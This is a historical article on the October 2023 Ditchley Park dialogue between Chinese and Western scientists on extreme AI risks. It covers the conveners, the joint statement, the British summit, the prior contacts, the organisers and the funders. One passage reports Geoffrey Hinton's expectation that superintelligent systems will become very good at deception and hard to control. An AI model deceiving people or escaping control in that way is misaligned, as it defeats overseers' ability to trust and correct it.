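# The October 2023 Ditchley Park meeting of Chinese and Western scientists on extreme AI risks

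## What the meeting was and why it was held in October 2023

From 18 to 20 October 2023, more than twenty AI scientists and governance experts from China, the United States, Canada, the UK and other European countries met at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, for the first International Dialogue on AI Safety. Four scientists called the meeting: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, both of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Nineteen people signed a joint statement, which the organisers published in English and Chinese at the end of the month. The signatories warned that AI may threaten humanity's existence within decades. They asked governments to set red lines that no AI system may cross, and leading developers to spend at least a third of their research money on safety.

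The organisers wanted the participants to reach a shared understanding of the risks, to inform talks between governments, and to prepare for more cooperation. FAR.AI, the non-profit that ran the event, gave the purpose of that cooperation as preventing worst-case outcomes "including, but not limited to, human extinction" in *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). The press release issued by Russell's research group, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), lists the same aims but does not mention extinction.

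### Date and place

Tsinghua AIR, the Institute for AI Industry Research that Zhang heads, reported in Chinese that the meeting lasted three days, 18–20 October. The organisers published their accounts later, FAR.AI on 30 October and CHAI on 31 October, in the press release *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). CHAI put the meeting "earlier this month", which fits the Tsinghua dates and rules out the 31st.

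Much of the confusion probably comes from the web page for the whole series, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, which lists "October 31st" next to "Ditchley Park, UK", in the place where the entries for Beijing, Venice and Shanghai give the actual meeting dates. AGORA's *IDAIS-Oxford Statement (2023)* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, gives 31 October as the day the statement was "enacted". That word presumably comes from the database's categories, since no government enacted the statement.

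The meeting's location has also been misreported. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Nathan Gardels's essay on the third round of the series, places the first round at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre in Buckinghamshire, instead of Ditchley Park. The similarly named Bletchley Park hosted a separate event, the British government's AI Safety Summit, on 1–2 November.

### The terms the scientists used

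The October 2023 statement opens with a warning about "uncontrolled frontier AI development". Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a briefing for the Bletchley Park event, defines it similarly, as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". In a companion discussion paper, the UK government gave the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as the main examples. Because the definition refers to "today", a model can count as frontier AI one year and not the next, so a rule written for frontier AI needs some way to adjust as models improve.

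Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its designers intend and what accepted norms allow. The norms matter because a system that faithfully carries out a terrorist's plan does what its designer intends but is not safe. The signatories asked for systems that developers can show to be aligned, which is harder than building systems that behave well when observed. They also thought that even aligned systems could destabilise or disempower existing institutions, so alignment alone would not be enough.

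An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future. The second case includes a world in which people survive but can never take back control from the machines they built. A disaster that kills millions is not an existential risk if civilisation recovers. The signatories wrote that AI "may pose" such a risk "in the coming decades", but they did not estimate its probability.

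A red line is a behaviour or capability that an AI system must never show, together with a required response if it does. The October 2023 statement calls for the immediate shutdown of any system that crosses one, and of every copy of that system. The signatories did not say which behaviours should count, but participants in the second meeting, in Beijing, drew up a list five months later.

### The public argument and the British summit

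Specialists had discussed these ideas for years, but by 2023 their warnings were reaching prime ministers. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the following June governments across the globe were, in Verdict's words, "scrambling to get ahead" of the technology. Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street in May. On 7 June he announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. The government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, cited a warning from the week before, in which dozens of experts had compared the danger from AI to that from pandemics and nuclear weapons.

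The British government then limited the summit to misuse, such as an attacker getting help from an AI model with a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control over advanced systems. It left misinformation, bias and the automation of jobs to other international bodies and national governments. Many people in 2023 thought those present harms deserved the attention more, so the government took a side in a debate, and most of the Ditchley agenda reflected the same priorities. The scientists' statement also deals mainly with misuse and loss of control, although it mentions misinformation.

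The organisers most likely chose October because they wanted to inform talks between governments, and the AI Safety Summit, the first large intergovernmental meeting on the same subject, was twelve days away when the scientists left Ditchley Park. CHAI's press release begins with the words "Ahead of the highly anticipated AI Safety Summit". The summit had room for only about 100 people, including ministers, company executives and civil society groups, which left scientists little opportunity to work through a technical disagreement there. The British government had arranged four official preparatory events between 11 and 25 October, with the Alan Turing Institute, the British Academy, the trade association techUK and the Royal Society. The Ditchley meeting took place in the middle of this period but was organised privately, outside the official programme.

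Other texts from the same weeks made similar points. *AI Safety in China #4*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, reports that 24 authors, including Yao and Zhang, published "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress", which warned of an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous systems. On 30 October President Joe Biden issued an executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), a commentary written just after the summit, calls the period "a busy couple of weeks in AI", and the Ditchley statement had to compete for attention with all of this.

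### China, Britain and the United States that month

The summit also raised the question of whether China should attend. Britain invited China on 19 September, during a spy row at Westminster. LBC's *China invited to Sunak's AI summit despite Westminster spy row* (2023) reported the invitation alongside the arrest of a parliamentary researcher under the Official Secrets Act. VOA's *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit* reported that the Foreign Secretary, James Cleverly, defended the decision by arguing that Britain could not protect its public from AI risks if it shut out one of the leading nations in the field.

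Many in Sunak's party disagreed. The former prime minister Liz Truss wrote to ask him to reconsider, and Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) discussed the continuing controversy on 30 October, two days before the summit opened. Sunak addressed it in a speech at the Royal Society the week before the summit. *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together* reports that he conceded the invitation "might not have been the easy thing to do" and said there could be no serious strategy without trying to engage every leading AI power. When Chinese and Western scientists met at Ditchley Park, British politicians were still arguing over whether Chinese officials should attend a meeting on the same subject less than two weeks later.

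Relations between Beijing and Washington were poor. In October DailyAI, a news site, reported that the United States was planning further limits on technology exports that week. The two governments were not holding official talks on AI, and in November the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, was still writing about efforts to start them. Xi Jinping visited the United States that month for the first time in six years, but even afterwards a commentator in the South China Morning Post described relations between China and the West as cold. Some senior Americans wanted more cooperation. On 13 October, five days before the Ditchley meeting, Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison published "The Path to AI Arms Control" in *Foreign Affairs*, arguing that the two countries had to work together to avert catastrophe.

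On the morning of 18 October, the day the Ditchley meeting opened, Xi told the Belt and Road Forum, a gathering in Beijing of countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme, that China would launch a Global AI Governance Initiative. According to the Chinese government's report of the speech, he offered more "exchanges and dialogue with other countries" on AI. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) outlined the contents within hours, and the ministry's website carried the full text by 20 October. Three days later China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, sent the text to the Secretary-General and asked him to circulate it as a General Assembly document (*Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023).

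The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) has eleven points, and two passages are close to what the scientists were discussing. The first, in a point about testing systems according to their level of risk, is that organisations that research and develop AI should "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The second is that countries should work together against the misuse of AI by "terrorists, extreme forces, and transnational organized criminal groups". Concordia AI called the Initiative the most comprehensive document China had yet issued on international AI governance, and read the mention of terrorists as a hint that Beijing might be open to sharing information on such misuse. That may be right, but the text does not commit China to sharing information.

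The Initiative only partly resembles the October 2023 statement. It does not mention extinction, capability thresholds or shutting systems down. Much of it concerns the equal right of all countries to develop AI, and it opposes "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain, almost certainly a complaint about American export controls. It also calls for AI technologies to be made available under open-source terms, while the Ditchley signatories wanted governments to register powerful models, including open-source copies. Neither the Chinese ministry nor the organisers of the meeting connected the two events, and the shared date looks like a coincidence. Still, Chinese scientists who signed the statement could cite their own president's Initiative on human control and terrorist misuse, which both texts address.

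### A track II dialogue, and the Pugwash precedent

The Ditchley Park meeting was a track II dialogue, which brings together influential people from different countries who do not officially represent their governments. Track I is ordinary diplomacy between officials. Participants in a track II dialogue can speak more freely than ambassadors and can keep talking when their governments will not. However, they cannot commit their governments to anything, so what they agree on has force only if someone in power later takes it up.

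The best-known scientific example is the Pugwash Conferences, which began during the Cold War. In 1955 Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell issued a manifesto that called on scientists from East and West to meet and find ways of reducing the danger from nuclear weapons. About thirty of them met in 1957 in Pugwash, the Nova Scotia village that gave the conferences their name. Gardels credits the conferences with influencing the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. Pugwash won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

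It is hard to say how much Pugwash contributed to those treaties, because governments negotiated them and had their own reasons for doing so. Gardels is also not impartial about the comparison with AI, since he co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the third round of the dialogues. But the participants have come to cite the same history, writing in their Beijing statement of March 2024 that "international scientific and governmental coordination helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe" in the depths of the Cold War.

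At least one person at the Ditchley meeting had studied this kind of dialogue beforehand. Fynn Heide, who signed the October 2023 statement and was the press contact for the meeting, co-wrote *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), which came out on 31 October, the same day as CHAI's press release. The report draws on writing about track II diplomacy and on comparable past events to recommend best practices for organisers. It calls such dialogues "a promising way to reduce large-scale risks", a judgement that comes in part from Heide, whose work includes running them.

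The comparison is weakest on who controls the technology. In 1957 governments owned the bombs, so a physicist who persuaded an official had reached someone close to the decision, but private companies built most of the frontier AI of 2023. Gardels sees this as the reason the scientists are needed: the field's founders fear its misuse, those scaling it up have money and national rivalry behind them, and only "disinterested scientists" with inside knowledge might correct the imbalance. "Disinterested" overstates the group's independence, since its conveners included a former president of Baidu, one of China's largest AI companies. But that history may have made the convener more useful for reaching the companies than someone without industry ties.

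## Contacts between Chinese and Western researchers before the meeting

Several participants at Ditchley Park already knew each other. Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao had discussed AI safety at a conference in Beijing in June 2023. Two days earlier, Ya-Qin Zhang had hosted Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who heads the Future of Life Institute, at Tsinghua University. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences had been working with researchers at Cambridge since at least 2020. All five signed the October 2023 statement.

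These contacts partly explain who attended the meeting. It is less clear whether they explain why it was held, because the British summit less than two weeks later is another possible motive, and because the organisers announced the meeting without explaining how the four conveners had come together.

### Yi Zeng and Cambridge

The oldest of these links came from research on cooperation itself. *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020) examined the barriers that Europe and North America face in working with East Asia on AI. Its five authors, including Zeng, blamed mistrust between cultures and the practical difficulty of coordinating across distance, and thought both could be overcome. In an interview for Noema's *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh cited the Pugwash conferences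 as a precedent.

The two groups also ran workshops together. Zeng's centre at the Chinese Academy of Sciences organised one in 2021 with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge and a centre for AI governance at Tsinghua, according to the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Cross-Cultural Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh chaired the third workshop in the series in December 2022, which Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk described in *The 3rd International Workshop on Cross-cultural AI Ethics and Governance* (2023). The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *The 3rd Cross-cultural AI Ethics and Governance workshop* (2023) lists Zeng as a member of expert groups at UNESCO and the World Health Organization, and of the Chinese national committee on the governance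 of new AI.

Fynn Heide, who helped to develop the Ditchley meeting, knew about this work. He was the third author of a report by Guest and colleagues, who thanked Ó hÉigeartaigh for his comments on it. They chose to learn from three past events that resembled the dialogues they had in mind: Pugwash, the 1975 Asilomar conference on the hazards of recombinant DNA, and the Cambridge–Beijing workshops. But they noted that the workshops did not centre on catastrophic or existential risk, which was the whole subject at Ditchley.

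The Cambridge side of the partnership did not sign the October 2023 statement either. Ó hÉigeartaigh was not among the nineteen signatories, and none of them gave a Cambridge affiliation. More than twenty people attended the meeting, so a Cambridge researcher may have come without signing. The workshops seem to have been more useful to the organisers as an example to study than as a source of guests, apart from Zeng himself.

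### The open letters of March and May 2023

Two appeals that spring let researchers in both countries state their concerns about AI publicly. In March the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a pause in the development of more powerful AI systems. In May the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, published a one-sentence warning that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The British government cited this warning when it announced its summit a week later.

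At least two of the Chinese scientists who signed at Ditchley had already signed the one-sentence statement in May. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a history that draws on dozens of interviews, names Zeng as a signatory. Tsinghua AIR, Ya-Qin Zhang's own institute, reported in *Max Tegmark & Professor David Krueger Discuss the Impact and Risks of AI Development* (2023) that he and Tegmark had both signed.

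The evidence that Chinese scientists signed the pause letter is second-hand. Knight (2023), a journalist writing that June, quotes a source who said that a number of them had, including the director of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). This was probably Tiejun Huang, the academy's dean, who did not sign the October 2023 statement. Knight's source also said that the academy had long concentrated on more immediate risks but would now "definitely have more efforts working on AI alignment". His view was much more relaxed than the one in the letter, as he thought the problem was tricky because smarter models might themselves make things safer.

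The letters are weak evidence of a network, because people can sign the same statement without meeting, but they are better evidence of the signatories' opinions. Anyone drawing up a guest list in the summer of 2023 could see that Zhang and Zeng had been willing to sign a statement containing the word "extinction", and would not have had to guess how they would react to an invitation.

### The Beijing conference of June 2023

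Zhang spoke with Tegmark and David Krueger, an alignment researcher then at Cambridge, at Tsinghua on 8 June, the day after Rishi Sunak announced the British summit. According to Tsinghua AIR, they agreed that nobody understands well enough why modern AI systems work, which makes the systems' behaviour hard to predict. An odd answer from a chatbot does little damage, but they thought the same unpredictability would be catastrophic in a system that controlled nuclear weapons.

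They also complained that safety research lagged far behind the technology because the companies in control wanted profit. Tegmark wanted to use AI to make AI systems easier to interpret and to help people prove mathematically that a system is safe. Krueger urged people to slow the "AI arms race". Zhang spoke more generally, asking developers to be "Responsive, Resilient, and Responsible". The scientists at Ditchley took up the complaint about lagging research in October and demanded money for it.

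The BAAI conference, a large annual event, opened the next day. More than 200 researchers and practitioners took part in 2023, some of them online. China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference* describes AI risk and ethics as a particular focus that year. The Western guests included researchers from Meta, DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Russell, Tegmark and Geoffrey Hinton, the deep-learning pioneer who had just left Google to speak about the dangers of AI. According to the Global Times, Tegmark told the audience on the opening day that no country could deal with AI alone and that China was "uniquely positioned".

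The safety programme, titled "AI Safety and Alignment", ran on Saturday 10 June. Longport's *2023 Beijing Intelligence Conference* (2023), a preview for investors, lists Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, first, then a conversation between Russell and Yao, and Hinton last.

Altman, who spoke by video link, said the most about cooperation. "The stakes for global cooperation have never been higher", he told the audience, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Li's *OpenAI CEO*. Synced's *Forefront Dialogues With AI Luminaries Sam Altman, Yann LeCun, and Geoffrey Hinton* (2023) gives the fullest account of his proposals. He wanted international norms and standards, developed through an inclusive process, and a verifiable way for countries to trust that others were developing powerful systems safely. He admitted this would be hard and suggested starting with scientists, who could share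 technical advances in safety without giving up intellectual property.

(Synced's summary needs some care. It repeatedly prints "API" where Altman must have said "AGI", and has him praising China's "AI systems", whereas the Global Times (2023) quotes him on "some of the best AI talent in the world".)

Altman's idea of starting with scientists is close to what happened at Ditchley four months later, but the similarity means little. He was making the case for cooperation on a tour of more than twenty countries, and his speech did not commit OpenAI to sharing anything. No one from OpenAI, including Altman, signed the October 2023 statement.

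Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao (Yao Qizhi) discussed AI before they convened the Ditchley meeting. Wallstreetcn's *"Turing Award winner" Yao Qizhi talks with Stuart Russell* (2023) reports Russell's view that ChatGPT and GPT-4 do not really answer questions, because they do not understand the world. The headline warning from their exchange was that machines may try to change human behaviour, so people should not assume they are fair. Russell was most worried about the apparently unconstrained competition between technology companies. The October 2023 statement also asks governments to "rein in reckless competition", though many people shared that worry by then.

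Hinton ended the day more pessimistically. He expected systems more intelligent than people to arrive sooner than he had once thought and to become very good at deception. He knew of no case where something much less intelligent controlled something much more intelligent, and said he hoped younger researchers would work out how people could control such systems.

Guest and colleagues describe BAAI, which hosted the conference, as a quasi-government organisation funded by both the central government and the city of Beijing, and as one of the leading developers of frontier AI. At the conference it released a family of open-source language models with up to 33 billion parameters. Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening and represented China at the Bletchley Park summit that November. The Chinese scientists who discussed loss of control that weekend therefore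 did so at a state-funded event with a vice minister on the programme, and had little reason to think that a similar conversation abroad would get them into trouble.

HongJiang Zhang, a colleague or an outside partner may have approached the Western speakers, and the host's name on an invitation does not establish which of them did. Zhang signed at Ditchley as the academy's chairman, though Tsinghua AIR calls him an adviser to it. He was also a visiting professor at Ya-Qin Zhang's institute, which makes the two Zhangs one of the few pairs of Chinese signatories with a documented institutional tie.

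### Fynn Heide, Xin Chen and Concordia AI

FAR.AI writes in *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks* that it developed the Ditchley meeting with Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who then founded the Safe AI Forum to continue the series. According to SCAI's *Fynn Heide* (2025), a biography on a Singapore government website, Heide researched Chinese data and technology policy at the consultancies Sinolytics and Trivium China and at the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a think tank in Berlin. He then moved to the Centre for the Governance of AI, where he worked on technical progress and AI policy in China. He signed the October 2023 statement with that affiliation.

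Heide is therefore the only younger participant whose part in setting up the meeting is documented. From his background, he would have known whom to invite from China and what they could comfortably say in public, but he may not have known any of them personally before 2023.

Xin Chen, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, had the more direct personal ties. The Future of Life Institute's page *Xin Cynthia Chen* lists Chen as a 2022 fellow, so Tegmark's institute had chosen to support Chen's research the year before the meeting. Before Zurich, Chen graduated from the University of Hong Kong and interned at CHAI, Russell's research group. Chen also co-edited the proceedings of a safety workshop held in Macau on 21 and 22 August 2023, according to dblp, a database of computer science publications. This background would make Chen a natural person to have at the meeting, but it does not show that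 Chen carried messages between anyone.

Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, seems an obvious candidate for the broker of these contacts. Singer and colleagues say it has convened discussions of AI safety inside China. Kwan Yee Ng, one of its senior managers, handles its work on track II dialogues, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Kwan Yee Ng*. The host of the Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* introduces Concordia's founder, Brian Tse, as a policy affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Heide worked.

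But Concordia AI reported the Ditchley meeting as news and claimed no part in it. In the same issue of its newsletter, it announced that Tse attended the Bletchley Park summit and described its own recent work, including a forum where Tse moderated a session on 29 October. An organisation that lists its engagements so carefully would probably have mentioned its part in a meeting with two Turing Award winners. It might have kept quiet at the organisers' request, since Heide and his co-authors advised organisers to consider keeping some participants' names confidential. Without any positive evidence, though, it is more likely that Concordia AI was not one of the organisers.

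Coincidentally, Tse and Chen both graduated from the University of Hong Kong.

### How far the contacts explain the meeting

The organisers have said very little about invitations. CHAI and Tsinghua AIR do not explain who first suggested the meeting, who approached whom, or whether anybody declined, and neither does FAR.AI in *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety*. Any account of how the group came together therefore has to be inferred from who had met whom.

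It is reasonable to infer that earlier contacts helped bring about the meeting. Synced lists Russell, Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, three of the four conveners, on the programme of the June conference, four months earlier. HongJiang Zhang's academy hosted that conference, and Tegmark spent a morning with Ya-Qin Zhang the same week. The evidence is weaker for the fourth convener, Yoshua Bengio, whose documented connection with Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang is the paper "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress". All three co-wrote it, and it appeared at about the same time as the Ditchley statement. They must have been in touch while writing it, but that contact may have been part of the same activity that produced the meeting, so it cannot be treated as a cause.

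Yao, a Turing Award winner whom Xi Jinping has publicly praised, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu, both had a lot to lose from being seen with the wrong people abroad. Guest and colleagues warn that outsiders may see people who attend such dialogues as improperly engaging with adversaries, which could damage their careers. A scientist weighing that risk would probably prefer an invitation from someone he had already met over one from a stranger.

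These contacts are weak evidence of why particular researchers came to Ditchley, because famous AI researchers go to the same conferences and almost any twenty of them would have some history together. Hinton, Altman and Krueger were in contact with the same Chinese scientists that week, by video or in person, but none of them signed at Ditchley. If such ties were about as common among the people who stayed away as among those who came, they cannot have decided who attended.

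The dates are awkward for the theory too. Guest and colleagues trace the Cambridge workshops back to 2019, and yet those ties produced no joint warning about extinction for four years. What had changed by 2023 was the level of concern. Singer and colleagues find that Chinese technical experts had worried about catastrophic risk since at least the late 2010s, but that official attention went mostly to "content security", meaning control over what AI systems say about politics. By 2023 the Chinese discussion had widened to take in catastrophes that future systems might cause, and research on alignment was growing. On this account the network had been there all along, and scientists began to use it for a new purpose once more of them were frightened. (Guest is an author of both works, so they are not fully independent of each other.)

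The British summit is the main rival explanation, and both the organisers' stated wish to inform talks between governments and the meeting's location support it. Guest and colleagues advise holding a dialogue between Chinese and American experts somewhere relatively neutral, such as Singapore or Switzerland. But the first dialogue that Heide helped to set up took place in England, in the weeks before ministers from around the world met there for the summit. The reason for the location may simply be that the Ditchley Foundation was a partner in the event and had a country house to offer.

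The summit cannot have been the only motive, however. FAR.AI presented the meeting from the start as the first event in a new initiative, and the second followed in Beijing five months later. Organisers who only wanted to influence Bletchley Park would not have needed a series. Britain also did not invite China until 19 September, so unless the organisers put the meeting together in a month, they cannot have relied on Chinese officials being at the summit.

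The best clue to when the planning began is a small detail in the bibliography of Guest and colleagues, which gives 24 June 2023 as the date they consulted Chatham House's rule on confidentiality. They were thus already working on advice for organisers of such dialogues two weeks after the Beijing conference and seventeen days after Sunak announced the summit. This fits either explanation, but it suggests that people were considering the idea well before anyone knew whether China would come to Bletchley Park.

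The summit probably determined the date, and the June contacts probably let the organisers recruit the Chinese participants within a few months. Those contacts may not have been essential, because Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang were by then so publicly engaged with AI risk that a well-placed stranger might have persuaded them to attend. Heide and his co-authors also seem to have expected many participants to be meeting for the first time. They advise organisers to arrange social activities so that participants can build trust, and to make sure that everyone understands how little influence the others may have over their own institutions.

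## Who organised, paid for and attended the meeting

FAR.AI did most of the practical work. It wrote in *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* that it had "organized and facilitated" the event, in partnership with CHAI and the Ditchley Foundation. The four conveners contributed their reputations. Two of them, Bengio and Yao, had won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, so an invitation from them was more persuasive than one from FAR.AI alone. The organisers did not say in their announcements whether the four also drafted the statement.

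### The organisers and their partners

FAR.AI does research that is too expensive for a university and too far from a product for a company. Its founder and chief executive, Adam Gleave, signed the October 2023 statement. CHAI looks for ways to make AI systems provably beneficial. Russell, who founded and runs it, was both one of the four conveners and the head of a partner organisation.

The Ditchley Foundation was a stranger choice to host some of China's best-known AI scientists. It began in 1958 as a charity for the common benefit of the British and the Americans, and it now aims to renew "democratic societies, states and their alliances", according to the foundation's *The Council's Annual Report and Accounts 2023-2024*. In April 2023 it worked with the US National Security Council on a meeting about controls on investment in Chinese technology. In July, three months before the scientists'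 meeting, the CIA director, William Burns, gave the foundation's annual lecture and described technology as a primary arena for strategic competition.

Heide and his co-authors recommended meeting on neutral ground. Ditchley Park, an English country house owned by a transatlantic charity, hardly qualifies, but the Chinese scientists still came. They may have trusted the conveners, or the venue may matter less than the recommendation implies.

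The foundation also claimed a larger role than FAR.AI gave it, writing in its annual report that Ditchley itself "convened" the dialogue "to explore understandings and prepare for the Summit" at Bletchley Park. FAR.AI's version is more credible on who did the work, because the meeting's press contact had a FAR.AI email address. The foundation was also summarising a year of ten conferences and around 100 other sessions, and gave the dialogue only one sentence. But it linked the meeting to the summit more directly than FAR.AI or CHAI did, which supports the view that the summit was a large part of the motive, at least for the host.

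Heide, the press contact, had developed the meeting with FAR.AI and Conor McGurk. McGurk's role is less clear. CHAI's press release lists nineteen signatories without him, but the series' web page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, includes him among the signatories of the first round, which would make twenty. The organisers probably added his name later, once he was helping to run the series. Nineteen is the safer count because it comes from the list they published at the time.

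### Heide's advice to organisers

Heide had set out how he thought such a meeting should work in his report with two researchers from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the think tank that published it. The report gives general advice and does not describe what happened at Ditchley Park. The three admitted that they had limited experience of dialogues on AI safety. They relied partly on two handbooks by experienced track II practitioners, but those deal mainly with ending violent conflicts, so some of the lessons may not apply to AI.

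Above all, they recommended that participants work together on a shared problem rather than act like negotiators, so they wanted technical sessions on the agenda. Technical questions more often have a right answer, and people who have worked on one together may find it easier to discuss policy afterwards.

They also suggested that when a discussion gets stuck, the organisers can hand the question to a smaller working group, or a facilitator can point out what is blocking progress. They retold a case in which two groups each believed their own side's politics were messy and the other's orderly. Each was waiting for the other to move first, and the deadlock broke when the facilitator pointed this out.

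The authors recommended the Chatham House rule, under which people may use what they hear at a meeting but may not reveal who said it. They were less sure about keeping the guest list secret, because this makes it safer for scientists to attend but prevents them from gaining credibility by attending. One compromise was to name some participants and disclose that others had come. They did not think that organisers could keep names from governments, or should try to.

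They did suggest publishing something afterwards. American and Chinese developers might each avoid safety measures because they expect the other side not to reciprocate. A public text showing that experts in both countries are worried might weaken that expectation. This is probably the best argument for a joint statement like the one from Ditchley, although it only works if decision-makers read the statement and think its signatories matter.

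Guest and colleagues thought that a badly run dialogue could do harm in three ways:

- **It could make people keener to build powerful AI.** Someone who hears that AI could cause a catastrophe may conclude that it is extremely powerful and that their own side should have it. The authors had seen people react like this several times. They advised facilitators to keep the discussion on accidents, which threaten everyone, and away from military uses.
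- **It could weaken the people who care about safety.** Officials may take a private meeting for an unauthorised attempt to make foreign policy, which could provoke a backlash against the participants and their field. The authors wanted facilitators to make clear that everyone was speaking only for themselves.
- **It could spread knowledge of how to build more capable systems.** This might speed up development and make institutions reluctant to let their researchers attend. The authors thought the added risk was small, because researchers who want to share such knowledge can already publish a paper.

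The Ditchley meeting matched this advice in several respects. The participants came from a range of countries, they published a statement, and some of their names became public. But many private conferences do the same, so this is weak evidence that the organisers were following the report.

The same caution applies to the policies. Guest and colleagues listed proposals that a dialogue might discuss, including safety evaluations by outsiders, the tracking of large computing clusters and a better database of AI incidents. The October 2023 statement contains a version of each. Heide may have raised them at the meeting, but Guest and colleagues had taken them from well-known papers and surveys of experts, and most of the people at Ditchley would have known them already.

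### How the Safe AI Forum became independent

Heide and McGurk set up the Safe AI Forum to carry on the dialogues. It started in 2023 as a fiscally sponsored project of FAR.AI. Under fiscal sponsorship, an established charity receives donations for a new project and takes legal responsibility for it, so the project can start work before it becomes a legal entity. FAR.AI also shared its experience with the new team and always intended the arrangement to be temporary, according to its notice *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025).

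FAR.AI has given different dates for the end of the arrangement. *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks* dates the separation to the latter half of 2024, but FAR.AI's notice that the process "has now been completed" is dated 1 May 2025. Its report on the third round of the dialogues, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, dated 15 September 2024, still describes the forum as "a project of FAR.AI".

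These dates are compatible if the separation took several months. The forum first obtained its own status as an American charity, and the two teams then began to move its activities to the new charity. The 2024 grants also fit this, since one donor's money for that year's dialogues went to both FAR.AI and the Safe Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute, the forum's own legal entity. Most likely the forum legally existed by late 2024 and was running its own affairs by the spring of 2025.

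The two organisations are still close. Gleave joined the Safe AI Forum's board in a personal capacity, to provide continuity. The forum calls the dialogues its flagship programme, but it also does research on AI governance, advises other non-profits and runs workshops.

### The money

There seems to be no public record of who paid for the Ditchley meeting. FAR.AI and CHAI did not name a funder when they announced it. The only clue is the Ditchley Foundation's general policy of providing food and accommodation at residential events in exchange for participants' time and expertise. If the foundation followed that policy in October 2023, it probably covered the participants' stay. FAR.AI is the most likely to have paid for flights from Beijing, Montreal and California and for the organisers' time, but that is a guess.

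More is known about funding in later years, when the money went to the Safe AI Forum. The largest known sum came from Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker whose focus areas include risks from advanced AI, which recommended two grants to the forum totalling $1,167,513 for work on AI policy. Heide and McGurk founded the forum after the Ditchley Park meeting, so these grants must also be later than the meeting.

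Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, gave the dialogues $500,000 in 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee*, a page on which the fund lists some of his gifts, confirms the amount and lists its purpose as general support. The committee does not take applications, so it approached the dialogues itself. Tallinn and two advisers discuss possible grants with a few anonymous voters and then contact the organisations they like.

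Tallinn probably gave more than that. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also runs a yearly round for organisations that do apply, and its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) includes a further $580,000 of his money for the Safe AI Forum, through the charity FAR.AI. The fund warned that some grants in the round might fall through. If this one went ahead, the $500,000 was less than half of what Tallinn gave the dialogues and their organisers that year.

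The most recent known donor, the Packard Foundation, is a more general foundation. The page *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* in its grants database lists $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026, each for twelve months. All these grants add up to about $2.7 million. Some of that pays for the forum's other work, so these donors spent at most that much on the dialogues.

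Guest and colleagues had advised organisers to seek money from foundations that people do not associate with a political party, or with a hawkish or dovish stance towards the countries taking part. They cited Pugwash as a warning, because it lost credibility in the United States after taking much of its money from Cyrus Eaton, whom Americans saw as biased towards communism.

The known funders of the dialogues pass this test fairly well, as none of them is a government or a party. The Safe AI Forum also takes no money from corporate AI labs, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, but that promise covers only the forum and does not establish who paid FAR.AI's costs in October 2023. None of the known funders is Chinese, however, and a sceptic in Beijing could object to that much as Americans once objected to Eaton.

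The donors are less neutral about AI itself. Open Philanthropy and Tallinn both fund a lot of work on the dangers the scientists discussed, including some by organisations close to the dialogues. In 2024, Tallinn gave $4 million to Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded. In its round that year, the fund also recommended $383,000 for FAR.AI and $183,000 for the think tank that published Heide's advice. Open Philanthropy has given $2.5 million to the Centre for the Governance of AI, Heide's employer in 2023.

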